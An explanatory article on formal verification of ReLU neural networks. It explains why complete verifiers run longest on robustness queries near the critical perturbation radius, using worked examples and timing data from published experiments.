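# Why neural network verification is hardest near the critical robustness radius

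## Robustness queries, the critical radius and complete verifiers

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that proves statements about a trained network's behaviour on every input in a set, whereas testing only samples the set. Much of the field deals with image classifiers. A small change to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A verifier takes a network, an image and a limit on the size of the change, and tries to determine whether any change within the limit alters the network's answer.

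Verification time depends heavily on the perturbation limit. Verifiers tend to answer quickly when the limit is very small or very large, but in between they can run for a long time without returning an answer. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave every query an hour, and many still timed out at limits where the answers change from robust to violated.

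### Margin, region and slack

Most verifiers target networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each result, which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is on when its z is positive and off when it is negative. The last layer skips the ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so all the difficulty of analysing it comes from the on-off choices.

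The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the network misclassifies the input.

The region of radius ε around a reference input x0 contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x0 by at most ε. This region is a box, known in mathematics as a ball in the maximum norm. For a handwritten MNIST digit, with 784 pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.02 lets each pixel independently become lighter or darker by up to 0.02. A robustness query asks whether the network gives every input in this region the same class as x0, which it is assumed to classify correctly. An input in the region that the network misclassifies is a counterexample.

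One number decides the query. Let m(ε), the slack, be the smallest margin anywhere in the region. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, state the criterion exactly: the network is robust on the region if and only if this minimum is greater than zero. (They count a tie between two classes as a failure, a convention that matters only when the slack is exactly zero.)

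The slack never rises as ε grows. A box of radius 0.03 contains the box of radius 0.02, and the minimum over a set is at most the minimum over any part of it. The slack also has no jumps, because the margin varies continuously with the input. It starts at the margin of x0 and, if a counterexample exists at any distance, reaches zero at some radius, called the critical radius, ε*. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines ε* as the infimum of the radii at which a misclassified input exists. Other authors call it the adversarial radius or the maximum perturbation bound.

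A proof of robustness at radius 0.03 therefore also covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at 0.03 is also a counterexample at every larger radius. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) ran several radii for the same image in parallel and cancelled any query whose answer followed from one that had already finished. As the radius grows, the answer switches only once, from robust to violated, but the time needed to find it can rise and then fall.

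Each pair of network and input has its own critical radius. In the same work on robustness distributions, the critical radii for 11 of 12 MNIST classifiers were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which is skewed, with a long tail of unusually robust images. Any single test radius will therefore be far below ε* for some images, far above it for others, and close to it for the rest.

### A two-neuron example

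A network small enough to check by hand shows all of these quantities. It has one input x, the reference input is x0 = 0, and there are two classes. The correct class scores 0.5 + ReLU(x + 1), and the other class scores 1.5 × ReLU(x), so the margin is

0.5 + ReLU(x + 1) − 1.5 × ReLU(x).

The margin is 1.5 at x = 0. To the left, it drops to 0.5 at x = −1 and stays there. To the right, it falls by 0.5 per unit of x and crosses zero at x = 3. The slack is therefore 1.5 − ε up to radius 1, stays at 0.5 up to radius 2, and then declines as 1.5 − ε/2, reaching zero at the critical radius of 3.

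A sketch of the curve is enough to see this when there is one input, but nobody can draw the curve when there are 784 inputs and thousands of neurons. A verifier then has to determine whether the slack is positive without computing it directly.

### One run of a complete verifier

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, returns either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. A typical run has three stages, each requiring more computation than the one before.

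A complete verifier often starts with an attack, a fast search for a counterexample. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a step in the direction in which the margin falls fastest and moves the point back into the box if it has left. An input with a negative margin settles the query, but if the search finds none, one may still exist. In the example at radius 3.2, a search that starts just right of zero reaches x = 3.2 and finds a margin of −0.1, while one that starts just left of zero stops with a margin of 0.5 on the flat stretch beyond −1, where the gradient is zero.

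The verifier then tries to prove the query in a single step, using a relaxation. A relaxation replaces the set of behaviours the network can produce with a larger, simpler set, over which a lower bound on the margin is quick to compute. Since the larger set contains every real behaviour, a positive lower bound proves robustness. A negative bound is inconclusive, because it may come from a behaviour that no input produces.

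The crudest relaxation is interval arithmetic. At radius 2, ReLU(x) receives an input between −2 and 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2. ReLU(x + 1) receives an input between −1 and 3, so its output lies between 0 and 3. Combining the worst ends gives a lower bound of 0.5 + 0 − 3 = −2.5 on the margin, while the true slack is 0.5. The bound is loose because it combines an output of 0 from the first neuron with an output of 3 from the second, and no single x produces both.

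The triangle relaxation keeps more of the link between a neuron's input and its output than interval arithmetic does. Suppose the input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, write the relaxation as three inequalities on the output y: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). They enclose a triangle with the ReLU graph as two of its sides. For ReLU(x) at radius 2, with l = −2 and u = 2, the third inequality becomes y ≤ (x + 2)/2. At x = −1, where the true output is 0, interval arithmetic allows values up to 2, while the triangle allows values only up to 0.5.

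Minimising the margin over both neurons' triangles gives −0.25, reached at x = −1 with outputs of 0 and 0.5. This bound is much tighter than −2.5, but it is still negative, so it does not prove robustness. The relaxation gap, the true slack minus the bound, is 0.75. Current tools use faster methods related to this calculation. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and tightens them by gradient ascent.

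What remains is branch and bound: split the query into cases, bound each case separately, and split again wherever the bound is still negative. The natural places to split are the unstable neurons, those that can be both on and off within the region. A neuron that stays on, or stays off, throughout the region is already linear and needs no relaxation. Both neurons in the example are unstable at radius 2. Splitting on ReLU(x) gives two cases:

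- For x ≤ 0 the neuron outputs 0, and the margin is at least 0.5.
- For x ≥ 0 the neuron outputs x. The other neuron is now always on, and the margin is 1.5 − x/2, which is at least 0.5.

Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. On a real network, the cases form a tree with one split at each fork. A branch closes when its bound turns positive, and the verifier has proved the query when every branch has closed. If it finds an actual input with a negative margin anywhere in the tree, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample.

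A verifier can also split the input box into smaller boxes. Bunel and colleagues found that this works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but badly for images. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

The example passes through every stage as the radius grows:

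| Radius | True slack | Interval bound | Triangle bound | What settles the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | interval arithmetic |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.75 | 0.125 | triangle relaxation |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.25 | one split |
| 2.9 | 0.05 | −3.85 | −0.925 | one split |
| 3.2 | −0.1 | −4.3 | −1.15 | attack |

The triangle relaxation proves robustness at every radius below 5/3, and a well-placed attack succeeds at every radius above 3. In the unresolved interval from 5/3 to 3, both of these fast methods fail and only branch and bound gives an answer. This two-neuron example is too small to show proofs growing longer within the interval, because the same single split works at every radius up to 3.

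Not every tool follows this order. In the 2026 competition, NNV searched a fixed number of samples for counterexamples and then applied increasingly exact analyses, while Agate ran its attack and its splitting in parallel. The competition's baseline, SuperSimple, runs an attack and two relaxations, then stops even if the query is unresolved, so it is incomplete.

### SAT, UNSAT and timeout

Newcomers often read a solver's verdicts backwards, because the solver's formula describes a counterexample. SAT (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, so the network is not robust, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the network is robust. Reaching a verdict can take longer than anyone will wait, so the solver may also time out, which gives no information about robustness.

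Very close to ε*, the verdict can depend on how an implementation rounds its arithmetic, because a counterexample's margin can be barely negative in one implementation and barely positive in another. For 2026, the competition's organisers required the input of a claimed counterexample to satisfy the specification exactly. They gave full points if its output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, but did not count such a borderline case as evidence against a rival tool that had answered UNSAT.

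### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm can find one, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the size of the network in every case. Splitting n unstable neurons into on and off cases gives up to 2ⁿ combinations, and in the worst case a verifier may have to check them all. Katz and colleagues also found that verification can be much easier in practice, since their solver could ignore many of the neurons. NP-completeness describes the hardest possible instances, so it does not determine which radii are hard for a given trained network and image.

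Verification can also be hard in the worst case when the slack is far from zero. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) built networks that encode logical formulas and added random noise to every weight. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all such noisy networks. In these constructions, the network's maximum output is above or below the safety threshold by an amount that grows with the length of the formula and is about a twentieth of the largest output that a fully satisfiable formula would give. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. But the constructions show that a large slack does not always make verification easy, so any link between difficulty and the critical radius has to be an empirical regularity about the networks and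 verifiers that people use.

### The claim in three statements

In a small set of 27 test networks, Bunel and colleagues reported that properties were easy to settle when they held or failed by a large margin and much harder when the margin was small. Applied to the radius, this pattern becomes three claims that can be true or false independently.

- Well below ε*, queries are cheap, because a relaxation proves them with little or no splitting.
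- Well above ε*, queries are cheap, because an attack quickly finds a counterexample.
- Near ε*, queries are expensive, because the relaxation and the attack both fail and branch and bound has to do the work.

Queries at small radii can still be hard if the relaxation is loose, because it may fail long before the slack becomes small. The claim that large radii are easy depends on the verifier having an attack. In their warmstarting experiments, Bosman and colleagues used a general-purpose optimisation solver without an attack, and most of the queries they expected to be violated timed out.

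## Measured running times on both sides of the critical radius

To test these three claims, an experiment has to keep the network and input fixed, change only the query, and record the running time on both sides of the point where the answer changes. Two experiments from 2017 come close to this. Both used the Reluplex solver, so their absolute times are now mainly of historical interest, but the order of the times for each input is still informative.

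### Five inputs at five radii

In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one of the 45 prototype ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks at five arbitrarily chosen inputs. The network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and scores five steering advisories. These networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, so the margin has the opposite sign, but the robustness query is otherwise standard. The table gives the seconds taken to reach a verdict at each radius.

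| Input | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 (robust) | 609 (robust) | 24 (violated) | 239 (violated) | 135 (violated) |
| 2 | 5 (robust) | 57 (robust) | 285 (robust) | 1,167 (robust) | 5,880 (robust) |
| 3 | 1 (robust) | 53 (robust) | 99 (robust) | 436 (robust) | 863 (robust) |
| 4 | 7 (robust) | 656 (robust) | 1,168 (violated) | 977 (violated) | 2 (violated) |
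| 5 | 6 (robust) | 221 (robust) | 1,331 (robust) | 4,344 (robust) | 14,560 (robust) |

The critical radius of input 1 lies between 0.025 and 0.05. The running time rises about tenfold on the robust side and then drops to 24 seconds at the first violated radius, consistent with the claims. But at larger radii, the violated queries take longer again, at 239 and 135 seconds.

The answer for input 4 changes between the same two radii, but its slowest query is a violated one, which took 1,168 seconds at radius 0.05. The query at 0.075, at least one and a half times the critical radius, took almost as long. The time fell to 2 seconds at 0.1.

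Both irregularities are on the violated side, and they are unsurprising given the solver's design. Reluplex has no separate attack. It starts from values that satisfy the network's linear equations but may break some of the ReLUs, repairs those ReLUs one at a time, and splits on any neuron it has repaired five times. It finds a counterexample when a series of repairs happens to end with every constraint satisfied. A larger box contains more counterexamples but leaves more neurons to repair and split, so the running time can rise or fall.

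Inputs 2, 3 and 5 stay robust up to a radius of 0.1. A tenfold increase in radius multiplied their verification times by roughly 900 to 2,400, and the last proof for input 5 took four hours. These rows cannot show a peak because the sweep ends before any of these inputs stops being robust. The times are consistent with proofs taking longer as the radius approaches the critical value, but they are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that larger boxes take longer to verify.

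The 0.025 column helps a little to separate the two explanations. All five inputs are robust at that radius. Inputs 1 and 4, whose critical radii are below 0.05, took 609 and 656 seconds, while the other three, whose critical radii are above 0.1, took 57, 53 and 221 seconds. With boxes of equal size, the inputs closer to their critical radius took roughly 3 to 12 times as long. The difference is weaker at 0.01, where inputs 1 and 4 took 57 and 7 seconds and the others took 5, 1 and 6. Five inputs are weak evidence, and the number of unstable neurons can differ between boxes of the same size around different inputs.

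These running times are a poor guide to current tools, and even in 2017 they depended heavily on the solver. Katz and colleagues also ran eight simpler queries through Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation solver. Gurobi answered three in a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five, whereas Reluplex answered all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi's logs showed that it had to split on the five queries that timed out but not on the three it answered.

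### Fixing the region and moving the threshold

Increasing the radius in a sweep lowers the slack. It also widens the range of inputs to each neuron, which makes more neurons unstable and the relaxation looser. In the two-neuron example, the relaxation gap grew from 0 at radius 0.5 to 0.975 at radius 2.9, while the slack shrank. On a larger network, either the smaller slack or the looser relaxation could explain a slow proof near ε*.

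The two effects come apart if the region stays fixed and only the threshold moves. Keep the example at radius 2 and add a constant c to the score of the correct class. The true slack becomes 0.5 + c and the triangle bound becomes −0.25 + c, so the gap is 0.75 for every c:

- With c = 0.3, the bound is 0.05, and the relaxation alone proves the query.
- With c = −0.3, the slack is 0.2 but the bound is −0.55, and the proof needs a split.
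- With c = −0.6, the slack is −0.1, and the query is violated.

The neurons and their ranges are identical in all three cases.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with this structure in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, although they used it to demonstrate parallel solving. They again took one ACAS Xu network and five arbitrary inputs, and fixed the radius at 0.018. They checked whether any of the network's five scores could differ from its value at the reference input by at least a given tolerance. The slack is the tolerance minus the largest score change in the region, so raising the tolerance by 0.01 raises the slack by the same amount.

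This design is cleaner because the solver derives the same bounds from the input region at every tolerance, and so starts with the same set of unstable neurons. The set can differ later, since a solver may also use the condition on the outputs to fix neurons. The region has a large effect on Reluplex. According to the same paper, a small neighbourhood lets the solver determine that many ReLUs are fixed on or off, while a larger domain leaves more of them to split. The times below are in seconds, for runs on a single machine.

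| Input | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.02 | Tolerance 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (violated) | 7,548 (violated) | 38,161 (robust) |
| 2 | 1,272 (robust) | 989 (robust) | 747 (robust) |
| 3 | 460 (robust) | 480 (robust) | 400 (robust) |
| 4 | 17 (violated) | 774 (robust) | 512 (robust) |
| 5 | 1,479 (robust) | 1,115 (robust) | 934 (robust) |

Input 4 shows the whole pattern. The verifier finds a counterexample quickly, proves robustness slowly just past the point where the answer changes, and proves it faster further away. Inputs 2 and 5 show only the robust side. Their times fall by 41% and 37% as the tolerance loosens from 0.01 to 0.03, and region size cannot explain the drop because it stayed the same.

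For input 1, the violated query at tolerance 0.01 took 5 seconds, the violated query at 0.02 took two hours, and the proof at 0.03 took more than ten hours. The two hours probably include some proof work. When Katz and colleagues divided the conditions among five machines, the same query took 785 seconds, almost ten times faster. Five machines can speed up the query that much only if the parallel run skips some work, which it can do by stopping as soon as one machine finds a counterexample. The parallel times for input 1 still rise steeply, from 5 to 785 to 9,145 seconds. The experiment did not test a looser tolerance for this input, so it does not show where the time starts to fall.

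Input 3 breaks the pattern slightly, with times of 460, 480 and 400 seconds. The parallel times also rise and then fall (103, 134 and 93), so the increase is probably more than timing noise. A new threshold can lead the solver to split on different neurons, which may produce a slightly larger tree even though the slack has grown.

Slack also does not explain the differences between inputs. Input 1 at tolerance 0.03 and input 4 at tolerance 0.02 both have a slack of at most 0.01, because the property is violated for each when the tolerance is tightened by 0.01. Yet one proof took about fifty times as long as the other. A difference in the exact slacks, which are unknown, may account for some of that gap, but the regions also differ.

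*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a different kind of tool that shows the same pattern more sharply. The property it studies is stronger than robustness around one input, because each query covers every pair of inputs within ε of each other in a large part of the input space. In the symmetric version of the property, the two inputs must receive the same class whenever the network's confidence in both answers exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold exempts more pairs, which makes the property easier to satisfy, just as a looser tolerance does.

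Their tool, TwoSafe, bounds the two outputs and the difference between them, and splits the set of pairs when the bounds are inconclusive. One test network, HAR, has 500 ReLUs and recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe gave these results:

| Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | counterexample | 11 seconds |
| 0.7 | none | timeout at 2 hours |
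| 0.8 | none | timeout at 2 hours |
| 0.9 | robust | 11 seconds |
| 0.99 | robust | 7 seconds |

The answer changes at a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9, and the two queries in that range ran for more than 600 times as long as the neighbouring queries on either side. TwoSafe converts a threshold τ into a required lead of ln(τ/(1 − τ)) for the winning class over every other class. The required lead is 0.41 at a threshold of 0.6 and 2.2 at 0.9, so the required leads for the two slow queries fall between these values.

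Athavale and colleagues report that verification time generally falls as the threshold rises. This is true of their ACAS Xu network, where every symmetric query at ε = 0.001 was robust and the time fell from 6,914 seconds at a threshold of 0.6 to 146 seconds at 0.99. The HAR results also include a violated query, so they cover both sides of the peak. However, they come from one network, and the true answers at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 are unknown.

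### Sweeps that report averages

Other studies report aggregate results for many inputs at each radius. One of them, *Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), shows the three-part pattern in counts of outcomes rather than average times. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested a network that takes an image of one to three handwritten digits and outputs the digits in order. They checked whether a perturbation could make the output longer than the correct answer. For each radius, they plotted the share of images with a proof, with a successful attack, and with neither after 30 minutes of solving.

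At small radii, an integer-programming solver proved that no attack existed, and at large radii, gradient attacks succeeded. In between, a large share of the images remained unresolved. Wang and colleagues kept these images in their plot, so the difficult range is easy to see. The plot does not show whether the proofs slowed down before they began to time out, or how long the successful attacks took.

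Mean times can look quite different. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, worked with networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, which lets a solver for logical formulas handle the whole query. For a small MNIST network trained to resist perturbations of radius 0.1, they reported these results on the full test set:

| Radius | Mean solving time | Images classified correctly and robust |
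|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 s | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.0021 s | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.0713 s | 25% |

At radius 0.3 most of the images had a counterexample, yet the mean running time was still rising. The mean also rose for a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, roughly doubling from 0.0013 to 0.0025 seconds by the largest radius, where only 2% of the test images were still robust. Jia and Rinard expected this because a larger radius gives the solver a larger space to search. In their encoding, each extra value that a pixel can take adds a variable to the formula.

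These figures are evidence against the claim that large radii are quick to verify, at least for a solver that does not begin with an attack. But they do not rule out a peak in running time for each image, because the mean combines violated and robust queries. The mean is also sensitive to a few slow images. At radius 0.3, 0.01% of the queries on the MNIST network hit the limit of 120 seconds. That is one image in a test set of 10,000, and if the mean counts it as 120 seconds, it accounts for about a sixth of the 0.0713 seconds. Running time also depends on how the network was trained. For the same architecture trained at radius 0.3, the mean rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0006 seconds.

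*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of perturbation, in which an attacker can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. The radius is therefore the number of pixels, here three to six, and the mean time also rises throughout this range. On a fully connected MNIST network with 512 neurons, the verifier took an average of 0.3 seconds at three pixels and 10, 18 and 54 seconds at four, five and six. The share of images that it verified fell from 100% to 63%.

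### Why an average can hide a peak

Critical radii differ from image to image, so the mean running time at any one radius mixes slow queries with fast ones. Suppose that 100 images have critical radii spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 0.1, and that a query takes 1,000 seconds when its radius is within 10% of the image's critical radius ε* and 1 second otherwise. At any radius well inside the range, about nine images are in their slow window, and the mean is about 90 seconds. The curve of means is almost flat there, even though each image has a thousandfold peak. If the critical radii instead clustered around a typical value, as in a log-normal distribution, the curve would be a broad hump whose width mostly reflected how much the critical radii vary between images.

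Timeouts distort the picture further because they remove the queries that would form the peak. Statisticians call this censoring, since the experiment shows that a query needed more than the limit but not how much more. Deng and colleagues average only over the images that a tool verified. For a Fashion-MNIST network at six pixels, their verifier succeeded on 4 of 47 candidates, with a mean of 602 seconds. If the other 43 had all run to the limit of 1,800 seconds, the mean over all 47 would be about 1,700 seconds.

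Dropping the failures can even make the mean time appear to fall. On a small MNIST network, the mean time of an older tool in the same comparison, CoVerD+top-t-GP, fell from about 109 seconds at four pixels to 33 seconds at six. This happened because the share of images it could verify dropped from 92% to 31%, leaving only the easy ones in the mean.

Many sweeps also leave out violated queries. Deng and colleagues first ran an attack and skipped every image for which it found a counterexample within the budget. This makes sense for a study of proofs, but it removes most of the queries beyond ε*. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024), which compares training methods across several radii, includes an average over only the queries that ended in a proof or a timeout. Such an average can rise towards the critical radius, but it cannot show whether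 violated queries become faster to resolve beyond it.

Even without averaging, a sweep can also test too few radii to show a peak. Athavale and colleagues tested the HAR network at two radii. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, the symmetric query took 12 seconds at ε = 0.001 and timed out at 0.01. Running time rose between these two radii, but the results don't show what happens at larger ones.

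### Time against ε/ε*

A plot of running time, on a logarithmic scale, against ε/ε* could show the pattern directly. Every input would change from robust to violated at ε/ε* = 1, whatever its critical radius. The tested radii would have to extend well past ε*, perhaps from ε*/4 to 4ε*.

A plot would need different markers for robust and violated queries, and would show timeouts at the time limit with an upward arrow. A median is a better summary than a mean because it is still defined when up to half of the queries time out. Results with and without an initial attack belong in separate panels, because running times above the critical radius depend on the attack. Counting splits as well as seconds would help compare runs on different machines.

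For the two Reluplex inputs whose answers change, the critical radius ε* is known only to lie between 0.025 and 0.05. The ratio ε/ε* is therefore between 0.5 and 1 for the query at 0.025, and between 1 and 2 for the query at 0.05. Narrowing these ranges requires solving queries closer to ε*, which are the slowest if the pattern holds. Instances built with a known critical radius avoid this problem.

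A brief literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 with this plot, although an exhaustive search might find one. Suitable raw data probably exist. Elsaleh and colleagues searched for each input's critical radius with a sequence of queries, which would normally include some on both sides of it. However, they report time, solved cases and counts of the solver's internal steps on MNIST by method, not by distance from ε*. Bosman, Berger and colleagues also tested several radii per image in their work on robustness distributions, but they cancelled some queries early, so those queries have no complete running time.

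An estimate of the slack could replace ε/ε* on the horizontal axis. Troxell and colleagues call closeness to violation a basic source of difficulty, because a small positive margin may require a lot of branching or tighter bounds. They estimate it by sampling the region and recording the smallest margin found. This needs no verifier, but the sampled minimum can never be lower than the true slack, so some queries will be closer to violation than they appear. They also estimate how many linear pieces it takes to approximate the margin over the region, which can differ greatly between two queries at the same distance from violation.

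## Why proofs get longer as the radius approaches the critical value

The length of a branch-and-bound proof depends mostly on how many subproblems the verifier has to consider. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) treats this number as a good approximation to the total time spent on bounding. Explaining why proofs are slow therefore requires showing why the number of subproblems rises as the slack approaches zero.

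### When a case closes

The lower bound equals the slack minus the relaxation gap, so a verifier finishes at the root, without splitting, exactly when the slack exceeds the gap.

The same rule holds for every case further down the tree. Each case has its own slack, the smallest margin among its inputs, and its own gap. Splitting can increase the slack and reduce the gap. A case's inputs are a subset of its parent's, so its slack is at least as large. The split neuron also becomes linear within each case, which eliminates its relaxation error, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains.

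However often the verifier splits, at least one branch still contains the worst input of the whole region, so its slack equals that of the original query. The bound on that branch can improve only if the gap shrinks. With a slack of 0.5, the verifier can stop once the gap is below 0.5, but with a slack of 0.001 it has to remove almost all of the relaxation error.

To prove that a query is robust, a verifier also has to close every branch of the tree. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) changes the order in which a verifier visits open cases, which can help it find a counterexample sooner. But when the query is robust and each split depends only on the current case, the verifier opens the same cases whatever order it uses.

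### Shrinking the slack in a fixed region

Suppose the region and the splitting order stay fixed, and we subtract a constant c from the score of the correct class. Every margin falls by c, and so does the lower bound of every possible case. The cases that the verifier had to split before still have bounds at or below zero, so it has to split them again. Some cases that used to close may now have bounds below zero, and the verifier has to split those as well. The new tree therefore contains the old one. As the slack shrinks, the number of cases can stay the same for a while, but it cannot fall.

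*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) measures how solving time changes with the margin by which a property is true or false. The base network takes ten numbers that summarise a handwritten digit, has four layers of 25 hidden units, and predicts whether the digit is odd or even. The property was that the score for "odd" never exceeds the score for "even" by more than a constant. Changing only this constant moved the property in twelve steps from false by a margin of 10,000 to true by a margin of 10,000. Properties with small margins took longest to decide, whether they were true or false, and the trend was similar for all the solvers.

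How fast the tree grows depends on how much each split gains. Le Bodic and Nemhauser (2015), in *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming*, study a simplified tree in which every split raises the bound by l in one case and by r in the other. A case closes once its bound has risen by a total of G. The number of nodes t(G) is 1 when G is zero or less, and otherwise

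t(G) = 1 + t(G − l) + t(G − r).

For example, closing a shortfall of 6 with gains of 2 and 5 takes nine nodes. In verification, the shortfall G is how far the root's bound falls below zero, which equals the relaxation gap minus the slack.

If both gains equal g, every branch must be about G/g splits deep, so the tree has about 2^(G/g) leaves. Each reduction of the slack by g then doubles the tree. The tree also grows exponentially when the gains differ, and it grows faster when they are lopsided. Le Bodic and Nemhauser compare pairs of gains that add up to 16. With gains of 6 and 10, the tree eventually grows by a factor of 1.093 for each extra unit of shortfall, and with gains of 1 and 15, by a factor of 1.147. Over 50 extra units, the tree grows by a factor of about 84 in the first case and about 940 in the second.

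Lopsided splits do occur in networks. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works through a proof for a network with four hidden neurons. After some tightening, the bound at the root is −0.0942. Splitting on one neuron gives a bound of 0.0001 when the neuron is off and −0.0941 when it is on. The off case barely closes, and the on case is hardly better than the root. If the slack had been 0.0002 smaller and everything else the same, both cases would have stayed open.

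Real gains vary from split to split, so the recurrence gives only a rough estimate of the size of a particular tree. It does show that the tree need not grow without limit at the critical radius, because the shortfall approaches the relaxation gap, which is finite, as the slack goes to zero. A query with a tiny slack still takes little computation if its gap is even smaller.

Integer programming has theorems about the limiting case of zero slack, because solving an optimisation problem exactly means proving that no solution beats the best one by any amount. Only the relaxation gap then matters. *On the Integrality Gap of Binary Integer Programs with Gaussian Data* (Borst, Dadush and colleagues, 2020) bounds the tree size for a broad class of random problems with n yes-or-no variables. If the relaxation gap is at most G, with high probability the number of nodes is at most e^(2√(2nG)) times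 a factor that does not depend on the gap. This is only an upper limit, and it relies on independent random coefficients, which trained networks do not have. It supports the general role of the gap but gives no estimate for a particular network.

### What a larger radius adds

A sweep over radii also loosens the relaxation, and for a single neuron the added error is easy to calculate. Take a neuron in the first layer whose input before the ReLU is c at the reference image and ranges from c − w to c + w over the region. The half-width w is proportional to ε. As long as w is smaller than the absolute value of c, the neuron is stable and contributes no error. Beyond that point, the triangle relaxation overestimates the neuron's output by up to

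(w² − c²) / (2w),

with the largest error where the input to the ReLU is zero. The error starts at zero and keeps growing with w, eventually at about half the rate of w itself. A larger radius therefore increases the error even of neurons that were unstable already. In later layers, the ranges widen further because they inherit the errors of earlier ones.

With interval arithmetic or the triangle relaxation, enlarging the box never raises the bound of a case. The containment argument therefore also applies across radii, so with a fixed splitting order, the number of cases cannot fall as ε grows towards ε*.

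Loose bounds can increase running time even when proximity to the critical radius plays no part. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) describes a tool that computes a set containing all possible outputs of a network. On a power-grid benchmark, the time rose from 5.1 seconds at a radius of 0.01 to 72.7 seconds at 0.1, which the paper attributes to the growing number of unstable ReLUs. The share of grid nodes that the tool could verify fell from 54.5% at 0.02 to 2.2% at 0.05 and zero at 0.1, so the tool took longest at a radius where it verified no nodes. The size of the input region is enough to explain such an increase in time.

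### A ten-input example

A small family of networks makes it possible to count every case. The network has d inputs, the reference input is zero in every coordinate, and the margin is

margin(x) = 1 − (1/d) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_d|).

Two ReLUs compute each absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In a box of radius ε, the margin is smallest at the corners, where every |x_i| equals ε. The slack is therefore 1 − ε, and the critical radius is 1 for any number of inputs.

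Suppose the verifier uses interval arithmetic. Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and ε, so interval arithmetic allows each absolute value to reach 2ε, twice its true maximum. It combines ReLU(x) = ε with ReLU(−x) = ε, although no x produces both. The bound at the root is 1 − 2ε, and the gap is ε.

Splitting on the sign of x_i repairs this error for one coordinate. When x_i is at least zero, ReLU(−x_i) is zero and the absolute value is at most ε. The other case is the mirror image. After the verifier has fixed k signs, those k coordinates contribute at most ε each and the remaining d − k contribute at most 2ε each. The bound becomes

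1 − (ε/d)(2d − k).

This is positive when k is greater than d(2 − 1/ε). All branches are alike by symmetry, so a proof that needs k signs has 2^k leaves. For ten inputs the counts are:

| Radius | Slack | Gap at the root | Signs to fix | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 256 |
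| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 512 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 10 | 1,024 |

From a radius of about 0.91 up to the critical radius of 1, the proof has to split on all ten signs, so the tree stays at 1,024 leaves. After growing about a thousandfold, the amount of computation drops sharply just above 1, where every corner of the box is a counterexample and an attack can reach one by moving each coordinate away from zero.

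All 20 neurons are unstable at every positive radius, so the climb does not come from additional neurons becoming unstable. It comes from the smaller slack and the larger error per neuron. Adding a constant to the margin separates these two effects. The condition for a proof can be rewritten as

k > d × (1 − slack/gap),

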